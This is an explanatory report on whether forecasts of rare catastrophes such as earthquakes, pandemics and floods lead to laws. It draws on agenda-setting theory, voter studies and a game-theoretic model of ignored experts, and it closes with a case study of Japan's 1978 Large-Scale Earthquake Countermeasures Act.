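# Forecasts of Rare Catastrophes: Whether They Lead to Laws and How Long Their Influence Lasts

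## What does it mean for a forecast to drive a law?

A rare high-impact event has a small chance of happening in any one year and would do very large harm if it did. Examples include great earthquakes, pandemics, asteroid strikes and collapses of the financial system. A forecast is a statement that such an event may happen, with or without a probability or a date. It becomes a warning when it reaches people who could act on it, usually with a call to act. Most legislators who hear these warnings will never see the event while in office, but legislatures have occasionally passed laws because of them. A warning-driven law is one that a legislature passes mainly because of a forecast, before any comparable disaster has struck the people the law protects.

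### A small chance every year

Suppose a disaster costing $100 billion has a 1% chance of striking in any year. The expected loss, which is the probability times the damage, is $1 billion a year. If the chance stays the same and the years are independent, the probability of at least one such disaster in *n* years is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That is about 4% for a four-year term of office and about 26% for 30 years. The US Geological Survey similarly calculates in *We had a "100-year flood" two years in a row* that a house on land with a 1% yearly chance of flooding has a 26% chance of at least one flood during a 30-year mortgage.

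In this example, a program that costs $200 million a year and would halve the damage saves an expected $500 million a year, so by that measure it is well worth having. But in about 96 terms out of 100, the government that starts it will leave office having spent $800 million, without a disaster having occurred to show the program's benefit.

An estimate like the 1% is also much less certain for some hazards than for others. Hydrologists estimate flood odds from yearly peak flows at thousands of river gauges, but no such record exists for an event that has never happened. If the true chance in the example were 0.1%, the program would save only $50 million a year in expectation and would not be worth its cost. A few decades without a disaster would hardly help distinguish the two cases, because the probability of thirty such years is 74% if the yearly chance is 1% and 97% if it is 0.1%. So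 a legislator who doubts a forecast isn't necessarily being short-sighted.

### Where a warning can stop

A warning must pass through several stages before it changes anything. First, legislators must take up the problem, which political scientists call reaching the agenda. Then someone must write a bill, and a majority must vote for it. Funding is a separate step, at least in the United States, where a statute can authorize a program and Congress appropriates money for it later, usually a year at a time. After that, officials must write the rules and enforce them for as long as the hazard lasts.

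Scholars long treated the early stages of policymaking as one, and *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026) reviews later work that separates them. In one version, an "agenda window" produces a proposal, and a separate "decision window" determines what happens to it, depending largely on veto powers and party numbers. In a later revision, the agenda window produces only a commitment to act. That seems to better describe the response to many warnings, since it is easy to promise a worried scientist that something will be done.

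Few bills in the US Congress become law. According to TribLive, a Pennsylvania news outlet, the Congress that began in January 2025 was on pace after 14½ months to introduce more than 23,000 pieces of legislation and enact about 130, or fewer than six in a thousand. This rate makes passage look somewhat harder than it is, because many bills duplicate one another or are folded into larger ones.

The later stages matter as much, because a count of bills passed would treat a law that was soon weakened the same as one that lasted. *Enacting Forward-Looking Policy in a Democracy* (Fehsenfeld, 2021) follows four attempts to get long-term policy through Congress. A 2009–10 bill to cap greenhouse gas emissions passed the House narrowly, but its sponsors conceded so much to industry that they lost environmental supporters, and party leaders never brought it to a vote in the Senate. The Dodd-Frank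 financial reform became law with three Republican votes in the Senate, but within eight years the Trump administration had weakened it through new rules, smaller budgets, the courts and the appointment of hostile administrators. The Clean Air Act of 1970 passed almost unanimously and has kept its basic structure for 50 years.

The political scientist Rob DeLeo complained to Murphy, in *Getting Ready for Disaster*, that legislators ask officials to stave off threats but don't give them the money to prepare.

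### Streams, windows and focusing events

The most widely used explanation of why a proposal advances when it does is John Kingdon's, published in 1984 and based on interviews with people working on US health and transportation policy. He described three streams that run more or less independently. The problem stream holds the conditions that people want government to fix, the policy stream holds worked-out proposals, and the politics stream holds elections, interest groups and the national mood. A seismologist's forecast belongs to the problem stream, and a draft building code belongs to the policy stream. A policy window is the short period when a recognized problem, a ready proposal and political will coincide. Kingdon calls the people who work to bring these together policy entrepreneurs.

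Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) write that most windows of opportunity for new policy close before anyone can use them, because attention shifts to another problem before there is time to devise a solution from scratch. The solution therefore has to exist before the window opens. A scientist who has a good forecast but no draft bill is badly placed to get a law passed, even when everyone is listening.

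Kingdon's scheme is better at description than at prediction, because it is easy to identify an open policy window after any law has passed. Critics complain that its users don't define or measure the main concepts consistently. *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, by DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, responds to this criticism by setting out standards for future studies.

In this account, problems come to attention through indicators (case counts, accident rates), feedback from existing programs, and focusing events. Thomas Birkland defined the last of these more tightly. He calls an event a potential focusing event if it is sudden and relatively rare, does harm or reveals the possibility of future harm, concerns a particular place or community, and becomes known to policymakers and the public at virtually the same time (quoted in full in *During Disaster*, DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues,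 2021). He says "potential" because nobody can tell until afterwards how much attention an event will get. In *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, Birkland (2019) looks for effects within about two years and stresses that there may be none. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, but school shootings, which regularly dominate the agenda, seldom change the law. In *Extreme Event Agenda Setting and Decision Making*, Deegan points out that even when legislation follows a disaster, it often favors response and relief over mitigation and preparedness.

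A forecast lacks most of what makes an event focal. People do not all learn of it at once, and the experts have usually known for years. In *Anticipatory Policymaking*, which covers nanotechnology, pandemic influenza and global warming, DeLeo separates ongoing harms from "anticipatory problems", which people expect to arise in the future and debate for their possible effects. He had earlier called them "anticipatory-conjectural" problems, in a 2010 article on bird flu, and distinguished them by their acute uncertainty.

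Bird flu is the best evidence that Congress can respond to a danger before most of the harm occurs. DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues counted entries on new diseases in the *Congressional Record*, which reports what members say on the floor, for 103 quarters from 1995 to 2020, and compared the counts with the number of human cases worldwide. A rise of about eight bird flu cases was associated with roughly a third more entries. For COVID-19, a rise of about 1.7 million cases was associated with 70% more, by their reading of the coefficient (the usual conversion for this type of regression gives something closer to a doubling). Harm already done can't explain this response to eight cases, nearly all of them on other continents. Members feared a strain that could pass from person to person. However, the study measured speeches, which show attention at the agenda stage but don't show that a law followed.

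### A test for warning-driven laws

To say that a forecast led to a law is to make a causal claim, and the mere order of events won't support it. Some expert has forecast nearly every disaster, so nearly every safety law comes after a forecast. A law has a good claim to be warning-driven if it meets four conditions:

1. The legislative record (the bill, the committee reports, the hearings, the debates) cites the forecast.
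2. No comparable disaster had recently struck the people whom the law protects.
3. The timing follows the forecast, so that a proposal which had been stuck, or had not existed, moves after the forecast appears.
4. The measures fit the forecast. A law that answers a prediction about one region or one chemical should do something about that region or that chemical.

None of these conditions is enough alone. Citation is the weakest because policy entrepreneurs look for problems that fit solutions they already favor, and a frightening forecast can help sell a bill its sponsors wanted anyway. The fourth condition rules out some of these cases. What counts as "recently" in the second condition is a matter of judgment. Birkland's two years is a sensible minimum, but he accepts that some events affect politics for much longer, so an older disaster should still lower confidence that the forecast drove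 the law.

Fehsenfeld's cases show how much the second condition excludes. He chose three attempts at forward-looking policy, but the two major laws that passed both followed visible harm. Campaigners for the Clean Air Act used several serious pollution incidents in the years before it passed, and Dodd-Frank came after the 2008 financial crisis. The emissions cap rested far more on projected harm, and it failed. In 2009, most American voters told pollsters that they favored action on climate change but ranked it near the bottom of their concerns. Three cases, chosen partly because they were well documented, can't establish a rule.

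Laws about rare disasters can follow a forecast alone, a forecast together with a near miss, or a disaster. A near miss is an event that shows a hazard is real but does little or no harm to those who observe it. Japan's 1978 earthquake act may have followed from a forecast alone, while the ozone controls of the 1980s are harder to classify. Whether an event is a near miss depends on who is observing. An outbreak in Southeast Asia is a disaster for the families it reaches and a near miss for a committee in Washington. Birkland's definition of a focusing event includes events that only reveal a possible harm, so a near miss can qualify. Grouping laws that needed a near miss with laws that needed only a prediction would therefore overstate the influence of forecasts.

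### Measuring momentum

Policy momentum is continued legislative effort on a problem. Its measures are hearings, bills, votes, appropriations and enforcement, which correspond to the stages a warning has to pass. Much of the material for the United States is public. *Politics of Information* (2012) recounts how the Policy Agendas Project set out to build indicators of government activity from about 1947 onward. Congress also publishes running totals in the *Congressional Record*, where the *Résumé of Congressional Activity* (2026) lists 32 public bills enacted between January and June 2026.

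The measures don't rise and fall together, and one shouldn't expect them to. Jones, Larsen-Price and Wilkerson argue in a paper in *Essays on Policy Dynamics* that public priorities are reflected more strongly where institutional friction is low. A hearing needs only a willing chairman, while a statute must pass both chambers and normally needs the president's approval. A burst of hearings after a warning is therefore weak evidence that a law is coming. The calendar also distorts the counts. Members introduce more bills early in a two-year Congress and enact more of them late, so a fair comparison uses the same months of different Congresses.

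A measure of momentum should also account for what the laws do. Congress enacted eleven COVID-19 laws between March and the third quarter of 2020, one of them worth $2 trillion. DeLeo and colleagues found that these laws addressed the current emergency and did not try to change existing policies and institutions to prevent another. Counting bills or dollars would show enormous momentum, but a measure of momentum on pandemic prevention would have to exclude most of that money.

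### The warnings that nobody remembers

Histories of successful warnings are a poor guide to how often warnings lead to laws. If five of fifty serious warnings led to laws, a study of only those five might find that each had a respected scientist, a simple message and a friendly senator, and conclude that a warning needs all three. But if most of the other forty-five had them too, these features explain very little about why the five succeeded. A study therefore has to include the failures, which are harder to find because few records remain of a warning that nobody heeded about a catastrophe that never happened.

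One remedy is to start from a list compiled for another purpose. Allan Mazur of Syracuse University did this with 31 public warnings about the health risks of technology, from 1948 to 1971, which an earlier researcher had collected because they were controversial. With decades of hindsight, he judged 18 of them valid and 13 not, according to *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review in the magazine *Resources* of his book of the same name. The proportion shouldn't be applied to asteroids or pandemics, because these warnings were mostly about ongoing exposure. All of them had also already made the news, so warnings that nobody printed are missing. Still, 13 out of 31 is a lot of false alarms, and Mazur's publisher lists the harms of acting on them as wasted money, needless fear and regulators who lose credibility before the next hazard arrives.

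AI Impacts' *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020) looked for successful efforts to head off a severe problem a decade or more ahead, in order to find parallels to current work on AI risk. It examined 20 leads and found no clear examples and six possible ones. The leads came from web searches, friends and a bounty, which should have favored famous successes. But one researcher spent about half an hour on each case, and the standard was strict. An effort did not count as a clear example if it had broad scientific concern behind it or feedback along the way, and a law driven by a warning can have both.

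The opposite error is to mistake a successful warning for a false alarm. It is difficult to correct because the public sees no disaster whether a law prevented one or none was coming. DeLeo said in his interview with Murphy that nobody could test how good the pandemic planning for bird flu had been, because no outbreak came. Telling a success from a false alarm requires evidence about the hazard itself, such as a measured fall in a dangerous chemical or a building that stood through a later earthquake.

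## Why do legislatures usually wait for the disaster?

Legislatures may act late simply because politicians know that sending money after a flood earns gratitude, while spending it on preparation leaves them with nothing to show if no disaster comes before the next election. Good evidence supports this explanation, though the evidence supports a narrower claim than people usually draw from it.

### What voters reward

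In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared federal disaster spending with presidential votes in nearly every US county at the five elections from 1988 to 2004. They divided the spending into relief, such as payments for lost crops and grants to families, and preparedness, such as flood control and earthquake planning. They then estimated how a county's total spending of each kind in the three years before an election was related to its vote for the president's party, controlling for disaster damage, the party's previous vote in the county, lasting differences between counties, and national swings between elections.

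Raising relief spending from $1 to $10 a person increased the president's party's vote share in a county by an estimated 0.77 percentage points, or about one extra vote for every $27,000. The estimated effect of preparedness spending was slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Federal spending also favored relief, which averaged $3.05 billion a year between 1985 and 2004, compared with $195 million for preparedness, in 2008 prices.

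This imbalance would do little harm if preparedness didn't work, so Healy and Malhotra also estimated its effect on later damage. A 1% increase in preparedness spending over two election cycles reduced damage in the next cycle by about 0.105%. That means an extra $6.7 million prevented about $49.4 million of damage, or $7.37 per dollar spent. When they included benefits in later years, the total rose to about $15 per dollar spent, assuming a 4% interest rate and projects that lose 6% of their value a year.

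The often-quoted $15 is less certain than it looks. The standard error on the 0.105% is 0.042, so the 95% range for the return within one election cycle is roughly $1.60 to $13 per dollar spent, which is above break-even even at the low end. The $15 is also an average over past projects, and as the authors note, a government that funds the most urgent projects first will get less from the next dollar.

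The word "myopic" in the title could mislead. If voters had short memories, spending in the final year before an election should have counted for more than earlier spending, but it didn't. If voters were crediting the wrong president, projects that began and ended within one term should have earned votes, but they didn't either. Relief paid directly to individuals won votes, while relief that went to local governments, for example to clear debris, won none. Only 0.4% of preparedness spending went to individuals, so these data can't really show whether voters dislike prevention or like receiving checks.

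Disaster relief does not always help the party in power. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, the federal government sent more than $94.8 billion to the Gulf Coast, but the president's party lost heavily in the 2006 and 2008 elections. Healy and Malhotra suggest that early coverage of the mishandled rescue had already settled voters' opinions.

### Popular in surveys, invisible in elections

Election returns show what voters reward, which may differ from what they want if they don't know what the government has been doing. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, make this their main criticism of Healy and Malhotra. In their two large national surveys, a large majority of Americans favored spending more on prevention, even if it meant higher taxes or cuts to other programs. Respondents preferred prevention to relief and rewarded hypothetical candidates more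 for it. They also raised the subject themselves before the interviewers mentioned it, and kept their views after reading arguments for putting relief first.

Survey respondents don't have to pay for the spending they support. In earlier research that Gilens and colleagues cite, respondents who had learned what their state spent on preparedness and on relief wanted about six times as much spent on each. The questions about taxes and cuts partly address this problem. Ballot measures are better evidence because they involve real money, and those on disaster prevention passed as often as those on other subjects. But every voter sees the program and its price on a ballot measure, which isn't true of a line in the federal budget for strengthening riverbanks.

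Both findings can therefore be true. People may want prevention and still give no credit for it, because they hear about relief on the news but hardly ever hear about a drainage project. A program called Project Impact offers a small test of this. In the late 1990s the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million for preparedness, and involved local businesses and community leaders. Between 1996 and 2000, the vote share of the Democrats, then the president's party, shifted 1.9% more in their favor in those counties than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra call this only suggestive, since the chosen communities may have differed in other ways. The Bush administration canceled the program in February 2001, on the day of an earthquake near Seattle. The program had reportedly helped limit the damage from that earthquake.

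Politicians may also misread the public. Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022), whom Gilens and colleagues cite, found that state legislators wrongly believe their constituents care more about relief than about prevention, and also give more weight to constituents' support for relief. A legislator with this mistaken belief will neglect preparedness just as one with indifferent voters would, but the mistake is much easier to correct than the indifference.

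### The tragedy of the uncommons

All this evidence concerns floods, storms and fires, which strike somewhere in the United States every year. Wiener (2016), in *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, treats catastrophes that nobody now alive has experienced as a separate kind of problem. In the "tragedy of the commons", people ruin a shared resource, such as a fishery, because each gains by taking more. But they can see the stock falling, and some communities learn over the years to limit the catch. People have no such experience of a very rare catastrophe, and when one happens, it may be too late to use what they learn from it.

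Wiener names three causes of neglect. The first is the "unavailability heuristic". Psychologists have long known that people judge how common something is by how easily an example comes to mind, so an event with no examples seems less likely than it is. The second is mass numbing, which means that concern does not grow in proportion to the number of victims. A forecast of a billion deaths may move people less than a photograph of one child. The third, underdeterrence, is institutional. Lawsuits and punishment normally discourage people from endangering others, but the threat is weak if the damage would far exceed what anyone could pay, or would destroy the courts as well.

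The same psychology can also produce an overreaction. Wiener writes that the public tends to worry more than experts do about risks people have experienced and remember vividly, but less than experts do about the "uncommons." A rare event that has just happened is very easy to imagine, so rarity alone does not determine how people respond. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US government invested heavily in protecting passenger jets, and Healy and Malhotra suggest that the attention to airline security may have been excessive.

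Wiener therefore argues that the inability to learn from experience is a better reason to act early than uncertainty, which people often cite. Many uncertain changes, such as a new tax or a new traffic layout, can safely be tested by trial and error. He adds that precaution needs careful analysis too, because a measure against one catastrophe can raise the risk of another.

Gilens and colleagues accept that these biases exist but doubt they are strong and consistent enough to turn the public against prevention. They cite research in which people discounted uncertain future harm much less, or not at all, when the subject was the environment rather than their own finances. The response to bird flu is also hard to explain with a simple version of Wiener's account, because members of Congress reacted to a handful of cases on other continents. His argument seems strongest for hazards that have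 produced no cases, where the public has only the word of experts.

### Why people might ignore an honest expert

When experts warn of a rare event, people usually can't check the warning. *Cassandra's Curse* (Colo, 2021) uses game theory to show how such a warning can fail even if everyone involved is rational and the expert means well.

In Colo's main example, climate change, there are *N* contributors, which might be countries, and each chooses how much to emit. A country gains from its own emissions and suffers from everyone's. Only one expert learns how damaging emissions are, and she then sends a public message. She gives up nothing by sending it and the countries can't verify it, which economists call cheap talk. The expert wants the best total outcome for all the countries, and they know this.

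The trouble comes from that last assumption, because each country weighs only the harm its emissions do to itself, while the expert counts the harm to all *N*. Even if the countries knew everything she knows, she would want them to emit less than they would choose to. She can't order them to cut back, but she could frighten them into it by exaggerating the damage. They realize this and discount what she tells them.

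Suppose there are ten countries and the damage level, ω, is equally likely to be anywhere from 1 to 9, so its average is 5. Let each country's payoff be its own emissions minus ω/3 times the sum of the cubes of all ten countries' emissions. This is Colo's formula with an exponent of 3, where the exponent sets how steeply damage rises with emissions. A country that believes the damage level is ω does best by emitting 1/√ω. The expert, counting the harm to all ten, would have each country emit 1/√(10ω).

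| True damage level | Total emissions if the countries know it | Total emissions the expert wants |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (mildest) | 10.0 | 3.2 |
| 5 (average) | 4.5 | 1.4 |
| 9 (worst) | 3.3 | 1.1 |

An expert who finds that the damage is as mild as it could be wants total emissions of 3.2. The lowest total she can bring about by persuasion is 3.3, which is what the countries would emit if they were certain of the worst. So even she would like them to believe the worst, and she would want this more if she had found greater damage. The countries therefore learn nothing from an announcement that the damage level is 9, since she would make it whatever she had found. They ignore it and act on the average damage level, emitting 4.5 in total, even when she really has found a level of 9.

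Colo proves that no message can carry any information when the number of countries, *N*, is at least ½(1 + *b*/*a*), where *a* is the mildest possible damage and *b* the worst. In this case the threshold is ½(1 + 9), or five countries. Suppose the expert says only whether the damage is above or below some cutoff. The two messages are credible only if an expert whose finding lies exactly at the cutoff has no preference between them. This requires the "above" message to make the countries expect at least as much damage as she wants them to act on. After hearing it, they would expect damage halfway between the cutoff and *b*, but she wants them to act as if the damage were *N* times the cutoff. The halfway point is that high only if the cutoff is at most *b*/(2*N* − 1). With ten countries this limit is 9/19, or about 0.47, which is below the mildest possible damage, so no usable cutoff exists.

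Communication is certain to fail above the threshold, but it can also fail below it. If damage rises less steeply, with an exponent of 2 or lower, Colo finds that communication fails even with only two countries. Pessimism beforehand helps somewhat, because if the countries were already almost sure of the worst, his result would guarantee failure only with more than *b*/*a* countries. Here *b*/*a* is nine, so ten countries would still ignore the report.

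Colo calls this a second tragedy of the commons because, in his analysis, the countries emit too much and also lose the benefit of the expert's knowledge. In the worked case, however, the countries do better without that knowledge, because when they learn the damage is mild they emit three times as much as the expert would like. Averaged over all possible damage levels, the ten payoffs total about −11.7 if the countries always learn the level and about −10.4 if they never do. *Communication Failure* (Colo and Pommey, 2026) presents a later version of the model and treats the value of information separately from its credibility. It describes cases where information would help but isn't credible, and others where it is credible but wouldn't make the group better off.

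The main result depends on several assumptions, some of which are doubtful for the hazards in this report. The model assumes that countries can't check anything, but in practice people can check quite a lot, including case counts in an epidemic, measured concentrations of a chemical, and the position of an asteroid that amateur astronomers can follow. It also assumes that the game happens once, so the expert has no reputation to protect, and that no rival expert contradicts her. Colo acknowledges that other mechanisms let some information through in practice, and says he left them out to isolate this one. Finally, the gap between the expert and her audience comes from harm that people do to one another, so it should be much smaller for an earthquake, where the owner who pays to strengthen a building also gets much of the benefit.

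The result depends heavily on the mildest possible outcome. In Colo and Pommey's more general version, communication fails if the damage that each contributor expects is no more than *N* times the least it could be. With damage between 1 and 9, this gives the same threshold of five. But many warnings concern hazards that could turn out to be nothing, and then this condition can't hold. Colo and Pommey show that, under some technical conditions, communication can succeed if an expert who finds the mildest case would rather have everybody know it than leave them guessing. For example, an astronomer who calculates that an asteroid will miss the Earth has no reason to frighten anyone. People can then believe an all-clear, so they learn something when it doesn't come. But as the audience grows, experts lose the ability to distinguish credibly between a bad outcome and a much worse one, a distinction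 that matters greatly to a legislature deciding how much to spend.

Some evidence from outside the theory supports the mechanism. Colo and Pommey cite laboratory and survey experiments by Lupia (2013) in which people's beliefs about whether a source shared their interests and whether it was expert predicted whether they found it credible. Once Lupia accounted for both, party loyalty explained nothing further. This supports the idea that people discount experts whose goals seem to differ from their own, but it doesn't show that people discount them completely, as countries do in Colo's theory.

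### What officials do with evidence

Legislators differ somewhat from Colo's countries. They have staff, they can call rival experts to a hearing, and part of their job is to consider the total. Experiments with officials suggest that evidence can change what they do, at least in ordinary matters.

Hjort, Moreira, Rao and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, worked with 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. In one experiment, mayors and other officials were willing to pay for the results of policy evaluations, valued large studies more than small ones, and changed their own estimates when they saw the results. In another, the researchers told randomly chosen mayors about evidence that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. This raised the probability that a municipality adopted such letters by 10 percentage points.

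In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) asked policymakers, development practitioners and researchers to estimate the effects of aid programs, showed them new findings, and asked again. Participants changed their estimates more in response to good news than to bad, and they paid too little attention to how precise the findings were.

Neither experiment concerned a rare catastrophe. A reminder letter costs almost nothing, has few opponents, and brings in money while the mayor is still in office. A law against a rare disaster has none of these advantages, so the 10 points are probably closer to the largest effect we could expect than to a typical one. The inattention to precision is more troubling, because much of what matters in a forecast of a rare event is how sure the forecaster is. An official who ignores this will treat a 1% estimate based on centuries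 of records like a 1% guess.

### When the disaster comes

In Healy and Malhotra's county data, relief spending rose by about 0.07% where damage was 1% higher, but preparedness spending showed no detectable response. This gives little support to the idea that disasters move legislatures to prepare when forecasts rarely do.

*Focusing attention, defocusing policy* (Galanis, Ricchiuti and Tippet, 2026) sets out a model in which a disaster can make people more worried about the climate and also reduce the effort to protect it. A government that wants to be re-elected divides the country's output between consumption, rebuilding, and mitigation, meaning emissions cuts that lower the risk of future disasters. Voters treat a disaster as evidence about the climate and overreact, raising their estimate of the underlying hazard by more than a rational observer would. A disaster therefore always raises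 concern, but it also destroys part of the year's output and leaves things to rebuild, which makes it harder to spare money for mitigation. Mitigation falls if this effect outweighs the extra demand for it.

In the model, doubling the damage roughly doubles both effects, so severity alone doesn't determine whether a disaster leads to action. For very severe disasters, the two effects can grow at different rates, because each further loss makes the remaining resources more valuable, while each further rise in fear adds less to the value voters place on a small reduction in risk. The worst disasters may therefore be the most likely to crowd out mitigation. Galanis and colleagues derive this result only under restrictions on voters' preferences, and they leave some of the indirect effects unresolved.

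Their example is the winter of 1990, when eight major storms crossed Western Europe within 35 days. They selected the four countries where the number of climate-related disasters that year was more than four standard deviations above the national average (Denmark, Finland, Luxembourg and the Netherlands) and compared them with 12 other Western European countries. From 1990 to 2000, the four had on average 0.303 fewer mitigation laws each, about as many as the average country had in total over the period. The four countries passed none until 1997, although public concern had risen. In Luxembourg, where the storms did damage worth 3% of GDP, the share of people seriously concerned about global warming rose by 30 percentage points between 1989 and 1991.

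This is thin evidence, and Galanis and colleagues offer it as an illustration, not a test. The effect is only a third of a law per country. Finland counts as extreme because it recorded two disasters in 1990, when it normally had almost none. Belgium recorded six, as many as the Netherlands, but is in the comparison group because its usual number was higher. Germany and the United Kingdom are also in that group, although the deadliest of the storms hit both. A looser cutoff of three standard deviations moves Belgium and several other countries into the affected group, and the estimate then changes sign and is no longer statistically significant. Neither group had any mitigation laws before 1990, so we can't tell from earlier years whether the two would have passed laws at similar rates without the disasters.

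The research that Galanis and colleagues review gives wider support to a more modest claim, that disasters don't reliably lead to mitigation. Nohrstedt and colleagues (2021) examined 85 countries and found that the frequency and severity of hazards were generally not associated with better policies for reducing disaster risk. Rowan (2022) found no significant relationship between climate disasters and mitigation policy. Wappenhans and colleagues (2024) found that, apart from short-lived responses by Green parties, European parties did not pay more attention to the environment after extreme weather. However, Herrnstadt and Muehlegger (2014) found that unusual local weather made members of the US Congress more likely to vote for environmental measures.

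Part of the explanation may be that a place that has just flooded can protect itself better by raising its riverbank than by cutting its own emissions, which hardly affect its next flood. Giordono, Boudet and Gard-Murray (2020) compared 15 cases and found that when local governments do change policy after extreme weather, they mostly choose measures to manage the risk. The 1990 comparison leaves such laws out, so it can't show that the storms produced no legislation.

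A disaster sometimes leads voters in another place to pass a preventive law. In January 2005 California's Department of Water Resources warned about the Central Valley's levees, which experts described as a "ticking time bomb". Healy and Malhotra report that large-scale action came only after Hurricane Katrina broke the levees of New Orleans that August. The following year Californians voted on Proposition 1E, a plan to borrow $4.1 billion for flood control, including $3 billion for Central Valley levees. Its supporters cited Katrina in their official ballot argument. The measure passed with 64% of the vote statewide and received 67% in Los Angeles County, even though the main repairs would protect almost nobody there.

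## Did Japan's 1978 earthquake law follow from a forecast alone?

A forecast and a real earthquake, which killed 25 people in January 1978, both helped to bring about Japan's Large-Scale Earthquake Countermeasures Act. Japan's parliament, the Diet, passed the act that June. It gave the prime minister power to close down much of the coast between Tokyo and Nagoya if scientists announced that a great earthquake was about to strike there. No earthquake of that kind has struck the area since.

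### The missing earthquake

The forecast concerned Tokai, the coastal region around Shizuoka Prefecture, southwest of Tokyo. Offshore, one plate of the Earth's crust slides beneath another along the Nankai Trough. The sinking plate drags the coast inland for a century or more, until the boundary slips and the coast springs back in a great earthquake.

In 1969 Kiyoo Mogi, a seismologist at the University of Tokyo, looked for this pattern in land surveys taken about 60 years apart. As Mogi (2004) recounts in *Two grave issues concerning the expected Tokai Earthquake*, survey points near the great earthquakes of 1923, 1944 and 1946 had moved toward the sea, while those in Tokai had moved inland. Tokai had last ruptured in 1854, and he concluded that it was still storing strain and could produce an earthquake of about magnitude 8. The official committee coordinating prediction research marked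 the region for special observation in 1970 and raised its status in 1974.

The public became alarmed in August 1976, when newspapers reported the work of Katsuhiko Ishibashi, a junior researcher at the same university. He placed the next rupture under Suruga Bay and partly under the land, which meant much heavier damage in Shizuoka. Jiro Tomari, a former *Asahi Shimbun* journalist who has written a history of Japanese earthquake prediction, describes the reaction in the Seismological Society of Japan's collection of essays on the act, *地震発生予測と大震法および地震防災研究* (2017). The local paper led its front page with the story, people said the earthquake could come tomorrow, and within weeks the prefecture had budgeted ¥200 million for countermeasures.

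Many seismologists doubted Ishibashi's timing, and some expected no rupture before the 21st century. In November 1976 the coordinating committee broadly accepted his location but said it had found no warning signs from which to estimate a date. Seismologists were more hopeful about predicting earthquakes in the final days before they struck. According to reports from China, scientists there had predicted the 1975 Haicheng earthquake. The historian Kerry Smith writes in *Earthquake Prediction in (Modern) Japan* that a good number of scientists in four countries believed reliable short-term prediction would soon be possible.

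### Four days in January

The law grew out of a series of practical questions. Once the Japan Meteorological Agency had begun to collect the region's data in one place, someone had to judge what an unusual reading meant, and a panel of scientists took on that task in April 1977. The next question was what to do if the panel said an earthquake was near. Mayors could already tell residents to evacuate, but they had no power to halt work at a factory. In late 1977 Shizuoka's governor and a local member of the Diet each proposed a draft of a special law.

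The ministries opposed the idea, and officials told the Diet that prediction was still at the research stage. On January 10, 1978, the National Land Agency, which ran disaster policy, replied in writing that it would amend the existing disaster law instead. Four days later, a magnitude 7.0 earthquake struck off the Izu Peninsula, in eastern Shizuoka Prefecture. Prime Minister Takeo Fukuda then ordered a special law.

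According to Tomari, confusion over official announcements mattered as much as the damage. A swarm of small shocks preceded the earthquake, and that morning the Meteorological Agency had said that damage was possible. Many people took this for a successful prediction and blamed the prefecture for not acting on it. On January 18 the prefecture announced that a magnitude 6 aftershock was possible. This turned into a rumor that a great earthquake would strike at 6 p.m., and some districts panicked. The episode seemed to show that scientists could predict earthquakes and that the government needed rules for telling the public. Tomari also suspects that Fukuda's interest in emergency-powers legislation was a motive. The bill let the government deploy the armed forces before an earthquake, a clause the Socialists and Communists opposed.

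Officials' testimony in the Diet was much more confident than the science. The coordinating committee's chairman repeatedly refused to appear, saying the decision was political. Two colleagues testified in his place that highly certain predictions would be difficult. But officials who had recently called prediction experimental now testified that scientists could predict a magnitude 8 Tokai earthquake and that seismologists agreed they could.

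### Does the act pass the test?

The measures fit the forecast closely, since they applied only in places designated because of a particular expected earthquake. The record of why the law was passed is a little less clear. The Diet had discussed Ishibashi's forecast since October 1976, but the minister who introduced the bill gave a more general reason. In the passage quoted in the Cabinet Office's guide to the act, *大規模地震対策特別措置法*, he said that prediction had improved and that the government needed a plan for using it.

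Two earthquakes had recently hit Shizuoka, whose residents the law protects, but neither was comparable to the expected magnitude 8. The January earthquake did its worst damage on one peninsula, where an earlier earthquake, in 1974, had left 38 people dead or missing, according to a catalog by Yoshida, Tokunaga and Katsumata (1992), *最近の顕著な地震の表(1971年-1980年)*. Residents therefore did not need experts to tell them that earthquakes were dangerous. The 1971 San Fernando earthquake in California had already prompted an earthquake policy for Japan's large cities, as the Asian Disaster Reduction Center notes. The Miyagi earthquake of June 12, 1978, which killed 28, came too late to explain the bill, which the cabinet had approved on April 4.

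The timing is the strongest evidence that the forecast was not the only cause. Nobody had drafted a special law before Ishibashi's work, so the forecast explains why a proposal existed, but the proposal made no progress until the January earthquake. The Cabinet Office's list of earthquake laws, *地震対策に関する主な制度*, includes the earthquake that led to each of several laws but none for the 1978 act, which makes the forecast look more decisive than it was.

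The act therefore belongs with laws that followed both a forecast and a near miss, although the near miss was a disaster for families on the Izu Peninsula. Without the near miss, the Diet might still have amended the older law. A separate act with sweeping alarm powers seems much less likely, because the ministries had rejected one that same week.

### How the alarm was meant to work

The procedure ran from instruments in the ground to the cabinet:

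1. Strainmeters several hundred meters underground measured how far the bedrock stretched or shrank. The network eventually had 27 sites, according to The Japan Times.
2. If at least three sites showed a change, a committee of six scientists met to examine the data.
3. If the committee judged that a great earthquake was imminent, it told the head of the Meteorological Agency, who reported to the prime minister.
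4. The prime minister called a cabinet meeting and decided whether to issue a "warning statement".

Trains would then stop, including the bullet trains between Tokyo and Osaka, and police would keep traffic from entering the region. Banks, post offices and department stores would close, hospitals would stop seeing outpatients, and schools would send children home. People in areas at risk from tsunamis and landslides would have to leave. Anyone who disobeyed could face a penalty, and the state did not have to compensate businesses if no earthquake came. The zone covered 170 municipalities in six prefectures when the government first designated it in 1979, the Nippon Foundation reports. Later plans let shops in earthquake-resistant buildings stay open.

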